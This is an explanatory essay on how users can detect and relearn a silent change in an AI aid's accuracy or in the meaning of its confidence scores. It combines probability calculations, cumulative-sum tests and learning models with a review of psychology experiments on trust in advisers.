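
Users have to infer an aid's accuracy from whether individual answers turn out right or wrong. Even a good aid is sometimes wrong, so one mistake is weak evidence that anything has changed. Probability theory can be used to calculate the smallest number of outcomes that could justify concluding that there has been a change. Users usually need more outcomes than this minimum, and how many more depends on how they learn.

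### The fastest possible detection

In the easiest case, an observer knows that answers scored 90% used to be right 90% of the time, that the only possible change is a fall in their accuracy to 60%, and whether each answer with that score was right. She only has to decide whether the answers came from the old aid or the new one.

A wrong answer has a probability of 40% if the aid has changed and 10% if it hasn't, so it multiplies the odds of a change by 4. A right answer has a probability of 60% if the aid has changed and 90% if it hasn't, so it multiplies the odds by two thirds. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The logarithm of each multiplier is the outcome's *log-likelihood ratio*, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Here a wrong answer adds 1.39 nats to the log odds of a change, and a right answer subtracts 0.41.

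Let f again be the old accuracy at a score and g the new one. After the change, the total grows on average by

g · ln(g/f) + (1 − g) · ln((1 − g)/(1 − f))

nats per outcome. For a fall from 90% to 60% this is 0.31. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3 nats, so an observer who starts with even odds needs about ten outcomes. For a fall to 80%, the growth is only 0.044 nats and she needs about 68.

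If one case in five has a score of 90% and she learns only one outcome in four, she will have to handle twenty times that many cases.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Nats per outcome | Outcomes needed for 20 to 1 | Cases, if one in five has this score | Cases, if she also learns one outcome in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.012 | 245 | 1,225 | 4,900 |
| 80% | 0.044 | 68 | 340 | 1,360 |
| 70% | 0.154 | 20 | 100 | 400 |
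| 60% | 0.311 | 10 | 50 | 200 |

Under the last column's assumptions, a clinician who reads 40 X-rays a day would get two useful outcomes a day. She could detect the fall to 60% in a week, but the fall to 80% would take her about seven weeks. If outcomes arrive three months late, each detection takes three months longer.

These are averages, and small samples vary a lot. Four mistakes in ten answers give odds of 22 to 1. But an aid that is right 60% of the time makes three or fewer mistakes in about 38% of samples of ten, and the odds are then below 4 to 1.

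Improvements are no easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 60% to 90% takes about 13 outcomes, and detecting a rise from 75% to 90% takes about 41.

Assuming even odds at the start also makes a change easier to detect. If she initially puts the chance of a change at one in a hundred, she needs about 24 outcomes to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of a change after the large fall, and about 170 after the small one.

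In practice, a user often hears about mistakes but not about right answers. This delays detection only slightly. If she hears about a quarter of the mistakes and none of the right answers, she needs about 45 answers scored 90% to detect that their accuracy has fallen to 60%, compared with about 40 if she hears about a quarter of all outcomes. But she must also count the answers she hears nothing about, which few people would do.

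### When the size and time of the change are unknown

An observer who doesn't know how far accuracy may have fallen must spread her belief across many possibilities, most of which fit the outcomes badly. If she considers every new accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely, four mistakes in ten answers give her odds of 8 to 1 that accuracy has changed, compared with 22 to 1 for the better-informed observer. She needs about 13 outcomes to detect the fall to 60% and about 120, instead of 68, to detect the fall to 80%.

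She usually doesn't know when the change happened either. Older outcomes may come from the old aid, and including them dilutes the evidence. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, derive the correct odds for a system that can change once, at any time. Let q be the probability that the change comes just before any given outcome, and L the likelihood ratio of the latest outcome. Their formula then amounts to updating the odds O after each outcome:

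new O = L · (old O + q)/(1 − q)

Suppose q is 1% and an observer starts out sure that nothing has changed. She sees a wrong answer, a right one and two more wrong ones. After each answer in turn, her odds that accuracy has fallen to 60% are 0.04, 0.03, 0.18 and 0.76, the last of which is a probability of 43%. If she had instead started with a 50% probability that a change had occurred just before the first answer, the same four outcomes would have given her odds of 43 to 1.

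*Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* (Norton, Acerbi and colleagues, 2019) describes an ideal observer who faces both difficulties at once. The observer has to average over every possible time since the last change and every possible current probability, a calculation nobody does mentally while reading X-rays.

### Delay and false alarms

A simpler procedure is the *cumulative-sum test*, which quality engineers have used since the 1950s. It keeps a running score S. After each outcome, the observer adds the log-likelihood ratio and replaces any negative total with zero:

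new S = max(0, old S + log-likelihood ratio)

The observer raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. S is kept from falling below zero so that a good record does not delay detection of a later decline. Without this floor, 100 outcomes at 90% accuracy would bring S down to about −23, and after accuracy fell to 60%, the observer would need about 73 outcomes to get back to zero.

To detect a fall from 90% to 60%, she can multiply the log-likelihood ratios by five and round them, so that she adds 7 for each wrong answer and subtracts 2 for each right one. With a threshold of 15, which corresponds to odds of 20 to 1, she detects the fall after nine outcomes on average, but she also gets a false alarm about once in 150 outcomes when the aid's accuracy hasn't changed. If she doubles the threshold to 30, false alarms come roughly once in 3,000 outcomes, and detection takes about 18. The clinician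 who gets two outcomes a day would then wait nine days instead of four or five, and would have a false alarm every six years instead of every few months.

Raising the threshold is a favourable trade because the delay grows in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. The trade is much less favourable for small changes. After a fall to 80%, the score moves down by 0.2 per outcome on average, so a test tuned to the large fall detects the small one only through a chance run of mistakes. This takes about 31 outcomes with the threshold at 15, and could take far longer with a higher one. An observer who wants to detect both falls has to run two tests or accept more false alarms.

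### Four models of learning

People do not calculate likelihood ratios, and psychologists have proposed simpler rules for how they learn. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compares versions of the four rules below with what people using an automated aid believed about its reliability. The two-rate rule fitted those beliefs best overall. The participants judged the aid's reliability over all its answers, but the equations also apply to a single confidence score if the learner counts only answers with that score.

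In the shared example, a user has seen 100 answers scored 90%, of which 90 were right. After that, answers with this score are right 60% of the time. How long does it take her estimate m to fall to 75%, halfway to the new accuracy?

**The static Bayesian learner** assumes that the aid has one fixed accuracy and that every outcome is equally good evidence of it. If she has seen R right and W wrong answers, her estimate is

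m = (u + R)/(u + v + R + W)

where u and v express what she believed at the start, as if she had already seen that many right and wrong answers. If u and v are small, she needs 100 further outcomes to reach 75%, because the new outcomes then weigh as much as the old. It takes her 500 to reach 65%. Her arithmetic is perfect, and she is slow only because she assumes that the aid cannot change.

**The delta rule** moves the estimate by a fixed share of the latest surprise. Let x be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

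new m = old m + α · (x − old m)

The share α is the learning rate. With α at 0.1, a mistake lowers an estimate of 90% to 81%, and a right answer raises it to 91%. After n outcomes, a proportion (1 − α)ⁿ of the original gap remains on average, so at this rate the user closes half of it in about seven outcomes. Each outcome has 0.9 times the weight of the next one, so outcomes from more than about 40 ago barely affect her estimate.

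**The two-rate delta rule** runs a slow and a fast version of the delta rule side by side. The user goes by the slow estimate as long as the two are close, and by the fast one when they differ by more than a threshold T:

m = m_slow if |m_fast − m_slow| ≤ T, and m = m_fast otherwise

In one of the groups that Strickland and colleagues studied, the slow rate averaged 0.03, the fast rate 0.35 and the threshold 0.30. If both estimates start at 90%, one mistake lowers the fast estimate to 59% and the slow one to 87%. The gap between them is just within the threshold, so the user reports 87%. A second mistake lowers the fast estimate to 38%, and the gap now exceeds the threshold, so she reports 38%. If the next answer is right, the gap falls back within the threshold and she reports 85%.

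With these values, two mistakes in any four answers are roughly enough to trigger the fast estimate. After the fall to 60%, this happens within about six outcomes, but it also happens about once in 50 outcomes when nothing has changed. The user keeps returning to the slow estimate, which takes 23 outcomes to cover half the gap, so she may alternate between trusting and distrusting the aid for some time after a real change.

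**The change-point learner** keeps her estimate until the evidence against it is strong enough. Gallistel and colleagues proposed this model in 2014, and Strickland and colleagues sum it up in the phrase "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". She first asks whether the outcomes since the last change she recognised fit her estimate. One way to test this uses the same quantity as the ideal observer. If a share k of the n outcomes since then was right, she calculates

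n · [k · ln(k/m) + (1 − k) · ln((1 − k)/(1 − m))]

and does nothing while the result stays below a threshold. When it exceeds the threshold, she carries out a Bayesian test of whether to add a new change point. If she adds one, she ignores everything before it and estimates the accuracy from the later outcomes alone. If she doesn't, she has second thoughts about the previous change point and may remove it, which brings the older outcomes back into her estimate.

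With a threshold of 3 nats, the user in the example keeps her estimate at 90% for about 30 outcomes, then drops it to about 60% in one step.

| Model | Outcomes before the estimate first falls to 75% | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Static Bayesian learner | 100 | reaches 65% after 500 |
| Delta rule, α = 0.1 | 7 | reaches 65% after 17, then varies around 60% |
| Two-rate delta rule | about 6 | switches between a low estimate and a higher one |
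| Change-point learner | about 30 | falls to about 60% at once |

The figures depend on the chosen learning rates and thresholds, so they cannot be used to rank the models. For example, a delta rule with α = 0.01 would take 69 outcomes. The models do differ in the shape of relearning, which is gradual for two of them and abrupt for the others.

### Steadiness against speed

A user who follows the delta rule has to choose one learning rate for all times, and any choice is a compromise.

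| Learning rate α | Outcomes to cover half a gap | Estimate after one mistake, starting from 90% | Typical random error while accuracy stays at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34 | 88% | 3 points |
| 0.1 | 7 | 81% | 7 points |
| 0.3 | 2 | 63% | 13 points |

The last column is the standard deviation of the estimate once the user has seen many outcomes, √(α · f · (1 − f)/(2 − α)). Raising α increases this standard deviation but shortens the time the estimate takes to cover half a gap.

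Both errors affect whether a clinician follows the aid. Suppose she is right 70% of the time on her own and follows the aid whenever she believes it is more accurate than she is. With a learning rate of 0.3, a single mistake by the aid lowers her estimate of its accuracy from 90% to 63%, and she stops following it even though it is still right 90% of the time. With a rate of 0.02, she keeps following the aid for about 54 outcomes after its accuracy has fallen to 60%.

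A better learner would use a low learning rate while the aid is stable and a high one just after a change. The two-rate rule does this crudely, and the change-point learner does it by discarding old outcomes. Both need a threshold, so they face the same trade-off as the cumulative-sum test, in which a lower threshold detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. They still manage this trade-off better than a fixed learning rate does.

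### Why long good experience can slow relearning

The static Bayesian learner's delay grows in proportion to her experience. After 1,000 good outcomes, she needs 1,000 more outcomes to move her estimate halfway to the new value. Her estimate behaves like a delta rule whose learning rate is one divided by the number of outcomes so far, so each new outcome moves it less than the one before.

The change-point learner also reacts more slowly after a long good record, though she doesn't slow down as much. Her first test pools all outcomes since the last change point, so a long good record dilutes a short bad one. In the example, she took about 30 outcomes to react after 100 good ones, and she would take more than 80 after 1,000.

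If an aid has gone through 1,000 outcomes without changing, changes are probably rare, so someone who allows for change should want a little more evidence before believing that one has happened. Each tenfold fall in the prior odds of a change adds about seven outcomes to the number she needs if accuracy drops to 60%, and about 52 if it drops to 80%. Long experience therefore justifies some extra delay, but far less than the static learner's.

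Under a delta rule with a fixed rate, once a user has seen the first few dozen outcomes, further experience before a change doesn't affect how fast she relearns. Researchers could therefore test the two models by giving some people 50 good outcomes and others 500 before the same change. It would be evidence against the static learner if both groups relearned equally fast, and against the delta rule if the second group took ten times as long.

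Experience can also delay relearning by reducing how many outcomes a user sees. A clinician who has learned to sign off the 90% readings quickly may stop checking how they turned out. If she used to learn the outcome of one case in four and now learns one in twenty, she will need five times as many cases to lower her estimate under any of these rules.

### When people react too little or too much

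The models describe how someone might learn, and psychologists have tested how people judge changes when they know one may come. Massey and Wu ran three experiments in which a computer drew balls from a mostly red bin and, before any draw, might switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants knew the probability of a switch at each draw, which ranged from 2% to 20%. They also knew the share of red balls in each bin, which ranged from 60% in the first and 40% in the second to 90% and 10%. A blue ball therefore multiplied the odds that a switch had happened by between 1.5 and 9.

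After each ball in the first experiment, 40 people estimated the probability of a switch. In the median case, a blue ball should have raised their estimates by 16 percentage points, but it raised them by 8. The gap was largest when switches were common and the bins were very different, where estimates should have risen by 23 points but rose by 12.

In the third experiment, 50 people predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each success. They now changed their predictions too often, 16% of the time compared with 11% under the best strategy. They first predicted blue when the probability of a switch was 90% on average if switches were common and the bins very different, but at 11% if switches were rare and the bins similar. In both conditions, they should have done so at 50%.

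Massey and Wu call the cause *system neglect*. People respond to the balls they see and give too little weight to how reliable the balls are as evidence and how often the system changes. Griffin and Tversky had described a related error in 1992. People deciding whether a coin favours heads or tails by a known amount find four heads in five throws more convincing than 32 heads in 60, although the second result is slightly stronger evidence.

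Random errors could produce the same pattern, since someone who should answer 95% has more room to err downwards than upwards. Massey and Wu addressed this in their second experiment by choosing sequences for which the right answer was always near 40%, 50% or 60%. The pattern remained, and 29 of the 32 participants showed it in most comparisons. It also persisted despite practice in the first experiment, where participants improved during the first few rounds and hardly at all after that.

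Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, found the same pattern in 30 people whose brain activity they recorded, with the chance of a switch as low as 1% per draw. How much participants neglected the reliability of the signals was unrelated to how much they neglected the frequency of change, though a modest relation could have gone undetected in a sample of 30. If the two are separate, telling users how often a model is updated would not by itself help them judge how much evidence one mistake provides.

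An AI aid resembles the condition in which people over-react. A clinician who learns the outcomes of two cases a day that the AI scored at 90% sees about 500 a year. With one update a year, the chance of a change at each outcome (q) is about 0.2%, lower than in any of these experiments. If accuracy falls to 80%, the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, so a mistake only doubles the odds that a change has occurred. If the pattern extends to such rare changes, a user who expects updates may give up on an aid whose accuracy has not changed after a few chance errors.

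All of these participants knew that a change was possible and how likely it was. With a silent update, the clinician may never have considered the possibility, and someone who takes q to be zero will explain every run of mistakes as bad luck.

Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, tested how much it matters whether people know that a probability might change. Sixty people watched 2,000 draws from a box of coloured rings and estimated the share of blue ones after each draw, while the true share slowly rose and fell. The half who knew that the contents might change were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 30 for the others.

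Nearly all of that benefit came from the version of the task in which participants had to drag a slider to revise an estimate. There, the information cut the average error from 31 to 16 points. When the slider followed the mouse, so that revising took almost no effort, the information cut the error only from 28 to 26. Forsgren and colleagues suggest that people infer from a task's design how often they should revise. Someone who has to work to revise an estimate, and isn't told about possible changes, may conclude that she doesn't need to revise it often.

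The experiment also weakens an argument for the change-point learner. Earlier studies found that people keep the same estimate for many draws and then change it abruptly, which Gallistel and colleagues took as evidence that people test hypotheses rather than adjust after every outcome. But people kept an estimate for about 40 draws on average in the version with the slider and no information, compared with about five when they had the easy slider and the information. A user whose behaviour stays the same for weeks may therefore have already begun to doubt the aid.

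## Experiments on learning what an AI's confidence is worth

Learning how often an AI aid is right at each confidence score is harder than learning how often it is right overall, because the user has to track outcomes separately for each score. A few experiments have tested whether people can do this. In nearly all of them, participants learn to use an unfamiliar aid whose scores keep the same meaning throughout. In one, a short run of faulty scores interrupts sound ones. These experiments provide only indirect evidence about silent updates.

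### Fifty trials with an unfamiliar AI

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of a simulated AI. On each of 50 trials, participants watched a one-second animation of moving coloured dots. The AI then answered which colour had the most dots and gave a confidence score, rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the answer was right, learned the outcome immediately, and earned a cent for each correct judgement.

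The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so looking harder did not help. The AI was right half the time, so always agreeing with it did not help either. Participants could do better than chance only by learning what the scores meant.

| Version of the AI | Median score of its right answers | Median score of its wrong answers | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 | Baseline trust b, first → last trial |
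|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% | 0.61 → 0.27 |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% | 0.62 → −1.9 |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% | 0.57 → 2.5 |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% | 0.60 → 0.45 |

Participants improved with every version of the AI, and half of them finished within nine minutes. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten, when they accepted 92% of its right answers. By the end they did as well as people whose AI had no such bias. Participants with the reversed AI, which was more likely to be wrong when its confidence was high, began below chance and were still doing much worse than the others at the end.

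Li and Steyvers kept the scores of right and wrong answers far apart to help people learn, which made the task much easier than adjusting to a silent update. Their published distributions imply that the standard AI was right on about 96% of the answers it scored at 60% and about 4% of those it scored at 40%. The overconfident AI was right on about a quarter of its 70% answers and 95% of its 80% answers. Participants therefore only had to find a cut-off score that separated nearly all the right answers from nearly all the wrong ones. If a clinician's AI is now right on six in ten of the answers it scores at 90%, those right and wrong answers have the same score, so no cut-off will separate them.

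### How one mistake changes the whole mapping

Li and Steyvers fitted the participants' judgements with their two-parameter mapping of baseline trust b and sensitivity w. After each outcome, a participant who follows their rule changes both parameters, where x is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

new b = old b + α_b · (x − m(c))

new w = old w + α_w · (x − m(c)) · logit(c)

As in the delta rule, baseline trust changes by a fraction of the surprise, whatever the score. The change in sensitivity, w, also depends on the logit of the score, so outcomes at extreme scores change w most, and an outcome at 50%, where the logit is 0, does not change it. A mistake at a high score lowers w, but a mistake at a low score raises it, because low scores are supposed to accompany errors.

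For example, a participant who starts the overconfident condition with b at 0.62 and w at 0.55 believes that answers scored 90% are right 86% of the time. If the AI gets one of these answers wrong, the learning rates that Li and Steyvers estimated for this condition imply that b falls to 0.22 and w to about 0.46, and her beliefs change as follows.

| Score | Believed accuracy before the mistake | Believed accuracy after it |
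|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 55% |
| 70% | 75% | 65% |
| 90% | 86% | 77% |

One mistake at 90% lowers her trust in the 50% and 90% answers equally, although she has learned nothing about the 50% answers. If people learn this way, how well they cope with an update depends on which scores it affects. If the whole scale has moved, outcomes at every score help them correct b, so they need fewer outcomes than someone who keeps a separate count for each score. But if only the 90% answers have become worse, they will also start to distrust answers at 60% and 70% that are as good as before. The experiment could not test this, because each version of the AI kept the same scale throughout.

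The fitted learning rates differed after right and wrong answers:

| Version of the AI | b, after a right answer | b, after a wrong answer | w, after a right answer | w, after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Underconfident | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the most informative outcomes. A confident mistake is the clearest sign of an overconfident AI, and participants who used that AI lowered their baseline trust most after its mistakes. For the underconfident AI, the clearest sign was a correct answer with a low confidence score, and participants raised their trust most after correct answers.

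The problem with this reading is that participants did not know at the start which AI they had, yet the model keeps each person's learning rates fixed from the first trial to the last. Someone who already knew which outcomes were informative would have had little left to learn. The rates may instead summarize a process that changed during the experiment. The model fits well, matching 75% of individual judgements, but its learning rates are a poor guide to what users would do after an update, when they do not yet know which way the scores have moved.

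### Why some people did not learn the reversed scores

Li and Steyvers call participants non-learners if they correctly judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers. Non-learners made up 44% of participants in the reversed condition and less than 15% in each of the other conditions.

Both learners and non-learners began with a positive w, meaning they expected high scores to go with right answers. The learners ended with an average w of −2.15, so they had come to expect high scores to go with wrong answers. The non-learners ended at 0.01, so they had come to treat the scores as noise.

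In the model, the learners changed w faster than the non-learners. After a right answer, their rates were 0.14 and 0.04 respectively. After a wrong answer, the learners' rate was 0.50, more than thirty times the non-learners' 0.015. The two groups had similar rates for b, so the non-learners were not simply inattentive. Part of the gap in w follows from how Li and Steyvers formed the groups. They sorted people by their late judgements and then estimated the learning rates from the same judgements, and anyone who fails to reverse the scale will get a low rate for w.

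This condition comes closest to a stale mapping, because participants had to overcome an existing belief. But that belief was a general expectation about confidence that their experience with this AI had never confirmed. A belief based on long experience with one aid could be harder to give up, or it could be easier, because the user has a clear record to compare with the new outcomes.

Few updates would completely reverse a confidence scale. The more common risk is that the scores stop distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The non-learners ended with a w near zero, which is the right value for that change.

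### Distrust after a short fault

Dhuliawala and colleagues came closest to changing the scores midway. In their betting game, five confidently wrong answers after ten sound ones lowered people's later bets. Each person answered 60 questions about invented facts, so nobody could look up the answers.

Participants in this game bet on their own judgement of whether the system was right or wrong, so a bet measures something narrower than trust in the system. Someone who thought the scores perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would bet the full 10 cents every time, even when she rejected the answer. Lower bets therefore mean that people were less sure they could tell from the scores whether an answer was right.

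The sound scores were easy to interpret. Among the answers with sound scores, 70% were right. The right answers had scores between 45% and 85% and the wrong ones between 20% and 55%, so every answer above 55% was right. A participant who accepted only answers above 45% would judge about 91% of them all correctly. The faulty answers were all wrong and had scores between 70% and 100%.

Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of faulty answers, with between 27 and 39 people in each group:

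| Faulty answers | Change in bets after the fault, in cents | Average bet on the last 20 questions | Correct judgements on the last 20 questions | Earnings per question from the 19th on, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8 | 92% | 5.3 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 6.4 | 88% | 4.8 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 82% | 5.0 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.3 | 90% | 4.0 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 86% | 3.7 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.8 | 84% | 2.9 |

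The change in bets comes from comparing each person's bets before and after the fault. The drop after a single faulty answer could easily be chance. The groups are too small for differences between neighbouring rows to mean much, but the trend in earnings is clear.

Five faulty answers seem to have made people cautious without making them much worse at reading the scores. In their main comparison, Dhuliawala and colleagues report a larger gap than the table shows, with 78% correct judgements for this group and 89% for the group without a fault. The lower figure may include the five faulty answers, which most people would have misjudged. This group's earnings support the smaller gap. Someone who bets 5.4 cents each time earns about 3 cents per question if she judges 78% correctly and about 4.1 cents if she judges 88% correctly, and the group earned close to 4.1 cents.

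People bet more after nine faulty answers than after five, but earned less. They earned 2.9 cents on bets of between five and six cents, which implies that they judged only about three quarters of the answers correctly. They may have begun to learn that high scores meant wrong answers just before that stopped being true. If so, they are the only people in these experiments who learned what an AI's scores meant and then had to unlearn it.

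Participants stayed cautious after five faulty answers, betting an average of 5.4 cents on the questions up to the fortieth and 5.3 cents on the last 20. By the fiftieth question, a participant would have seen about 18 answers scored above 55% since the fault, all of them right. Someone who learned only from those answers, using a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, would have recovered about 85% of their lost confidence by then. Participants may have learned more slowly or expected another fault.

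A separate group of 40 people saw five right answers with confidence scores between 10% and 40%. Afterwards, they bet less than the group that saw no fault but more than the group that saw confident mistakes. They earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for the group that saw confident mistakes and 5.2 for the group that saw no fault. An update that makes a model underconfident could therefore harm users almost as much as one that makes it overconfident.

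Participants also came to distrust the AI on questions that the fault had not affected. In another experiment, they saw clearly labelled trivia and mathematics questions, and the faulty answers were all of one type. Bets on that type fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other type by 0.53 cents. Li and Steyvers's rule spreads a surprise across scores in much the same way. A user who notices an updated chatbot making confident mistakes about the law may start to doubt its arithmetic, which the update may not have changed.

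The fault lasted for at most nine questions, so the study measures distrust that persists after a fault ends. It does not measure whether people keep trusting an AI after it becomes less reliable. Participants had seen only ten sound answers before the fault, too few to build much trust.

### Scores taken at face value

In both experiments, participants learned after every trial whether the AI had been right. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) examined how people use an AI's confidence when the procedure gives them no such feedback. In the study, 184 people worked on 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26%.

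Fregosi and colleagues call the AI's advice calibrated when it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. The advice was calibrated on eight puzzles and miscalibrated (wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence) on seven. On the remaining five, the AI reported medium confidence. Seeing the advice raised the share of correct answers by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

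The reported odds of changing or keeping an answer show that participants followed advice more often when its confidence label was high. Among participants who started with the right answer and then received wrong advice, about 32% gave up their answer if the label was high and 12% if it was low. Among those who started with a wrong answer and received correct advice, about 65% switched to the right answer if the label was high and 14% if it was low.

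Across the whole set, the high and low labels were accurate on eight puzzles (high when the AI was right, low when it was wrong) and misleading on seven, so they were almost useless. A participant who had learned this would have ignored them. Participants could not have learned it without being told which answers were right, and they kept treating a high label as a reason to believe the AI.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people still sensed when the label was wrong, because they rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale). But participants who had solved a puzzle could see that confident wrong advice was wrong, and would have rated it as useless without any sense of how the labels worked in general. The difference is also much smaller than the one between advice with high and low confidence labels (2.48 versus 1.87).

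The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the calibrated and miscalibrated advice came with different puzzles, so some of the gap may reflect differences in puzzle difficulty. The experiment also had a single AI give both kinds of advice. It shows how newcomers use confidence labels they cannot check. A user who gets no feedback on whether the AI was right after a silent update is in a similar position, except that she relies on what she learned from the old model rather than on general assumptions about confidence.

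### Correcting for a biased adviser

Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, found that people mostly did not correct for a human adviser's bias, even though people have had far more practice with overconfident colleagues than with overconfident machines.

Sixty participants watched two advisers, whom they believed to be other people, guess which of two pictures showed a certain alien. The advisers marked their confidence on a slider without numbers, and after each guess the screen showed the right answer. Every 30 trials, participants also saw each adviser's number of correct answers and average confidence. After 120 trials, participants placed 60 bets without seeing the pictures or receiving feedback. They had only the two advisers' answers, which always disagreed.

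In the main comparison, the two advisers were equally accurate, but one was calibrated and the other's confidence was 15 points too low or too high. A participant who had learned this would add or subtract 15 points from the miscalibrated adviser's confidence before comparing the two. For example, she would follow the underconfident adviser unless the calibrated one's confidence was more than 15 points higher.

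| The calibrated adviser's partner | Lead in confidence the calibrated adviser should need | Lead that participants required |
|---|---|---|
| Underconfident by 15 points | +15 | −4 |
| Overconfident by 15 points | −15 | about 0 |

When the calibrated adviser was paired with an underconfident one, participants discounted the underconfident adviser's stated confidence when they should have adjusted it upward. They followed the calibrated adviser even when he was up to about 4 points less confident than the other, and 77% said they would rather work with him in future, although the two had been right equally often. When the other adviser was overconfident, participants on average took both advisers' confidence at face value, but individuals varied widely.

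Inattention does not explain the failure. In a control condition where two advisers were equally confident but one was more accurate, participants favoured the more accurate one by about 13 points, close to the ideal of 15. They had learned how reliable each adviser was, but either had not learned or did not use what each adviser's confidence indicated about accuracy.

This seems to conflict with Li and Steyvers's finding that participants corrected for a biased AI within 50 trials. Part of the reason is probably that the bias mattered more in Li and Steyvers's task. A small difference in score there separated nearly certain mistakes from nearly certain successes, so anyone who took the scores at face value lost money on many trials and found out immediately. In Stanciu and Fiser's study, the advisers' accuracy rose only gradually with their confidence, so a 15-point bias produced few striking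 mistakes. Their participants also watched the advisers instead of acting on the advice, and had to keep track of two at once. Real updates often shift the meaning of a score by 10 or 20 points, and for shifts of that size Stanciu and Fiser's less encouraging result may be the better guide.

Feedback on their own decisions does seem to help people use advice from human advisers. In the first experiment of *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants learned about seven types of adviser only from the outcome of each trial. Advice raised their accuracy from 42% to 51% on average. The gain was 16 percentage points when the adviser was more accurate than they were, and 11 points when the adviser's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones especially well. Participants still did worse than they would have if they had combined the two opinions in the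 best way.

People's opinions of an adviser may also differ from how they use the advice. Stanciu and Fiser describe a 2013 experiment by Sah, Moore and MacCoun in which participants rated confident but wrong advisers as less credible, yet ignored an adviser's calibration when they revised their own estimates. The advisers were always right or always wrong, so participants would have gained nothing by considering their confidence. The finding is still a reason to be careful with surveys in which users say they have stopped trusting an AI.

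### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have taught people what an AI's scores mean, changed that meaning permanently without telling them, and then measured how they relearn it at each score. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared bets within ranges of confidence before and after they introduced a fault in the scores, but the fault lasted only a few questions.

In three related psychology experiments, reported in *Learning in a changing environment*, people predicted outcomes from several cues, and the relation between cues and outcomes changed either abruptly or gradually. Participants responded to both kinds of change, apparently in the same way. A confidence score is also a cue to an outcome, so this is some reason to expect that users who get feedback will eventually adapt. But users may hold on to the obvious meaning of a score, which the cues in such experiments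 usually lack.

Other experiments have changed a human adviser's honesty. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* describes a participant who adapted when his adviser, helpful at first, began to mislead him halfway through the game. *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* used 153 trials, in which an adviser was consistently helpful for a while and then changed intentions rapidly. Those participants knew from the start that the adviser might have reasons to mislead them, whereas a user who has never heard of a model update has no such warning. Both studies also changed how often the advice was good at all levels of confidence at once.

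An experiment on stale mappings would have to keep the aid's overall accuracy constant, because participants might otherwise react to a general decline without learning anything about the scores. Suppose a calibrated aid gives scores of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally often, so it is right 75% of the time overall. Once participants can say roughly how often it is right at each score, the experimenters replace it with an aid that gives the same scores equally often but is right 75% of the time at every score. Overall accuracy is unchanged, but the scores no longer show which answers are more likely to be right. For another group, the experimenters could raise every score by a few points without changing the answers, which would change what each score means but not the aid's accuracy.

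A third group should start with the second aid and never see the first, to show how long the new mapping takes to learn from scratch. If the experienced participants need more trials than this group, the difference is how much the old mapping slowed them down. Without this comparison, slow relearning might only mean that the new mapping is hard to learn.

The experiment would also need to be much longer than existing ones. If an AI uses four equally common scores and its accuracy at one of them falls from 90% to 60%, even an ideal observer who knows what change to look for needs about 40 trials to detect it. Detecting a fall to 80% takes about 270 trials, or roughly 50 minutes plus training at the pace of Li and Steyvers's participants. People who do not know what to look for will take longer.

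Measuring beliefs at each score is difficult because people often leave their reported belief unchanged. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, the number did not change. On average, reports changed by about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, but those that did change did so by nearly the full amount. Reports were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the participant had expected.

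These were beliefs about the AI's overall accuracy, but the same would probably happen with beliefs about a single score. Biswas and colleagues point out that participants may report the same number even when their belief has changed, because the change is too small to report or because they tend to answer in round figures. An experiment on relearning should therefore also record whether participants follow the AI at each score. It should ask some participants about their beliefs only once, with the timing after the change varying between participants, because being asked every few minutes how often the 90% answers are right may itself prompt people to check them.

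## Experiments in which an aid's reliability changes without warning

Users can discover that an aid has become less reliable without looking at its confidence scores, because they see more of its answers turn out wrong. Several experiments have changed an aid's accuracy partway through a session without telling participants. Most of these aids showed no confidence scores, so the experiments measure how people relearn an aid's overall accuracy rather than the harder task of relearning what a score of 60% or 90% means.

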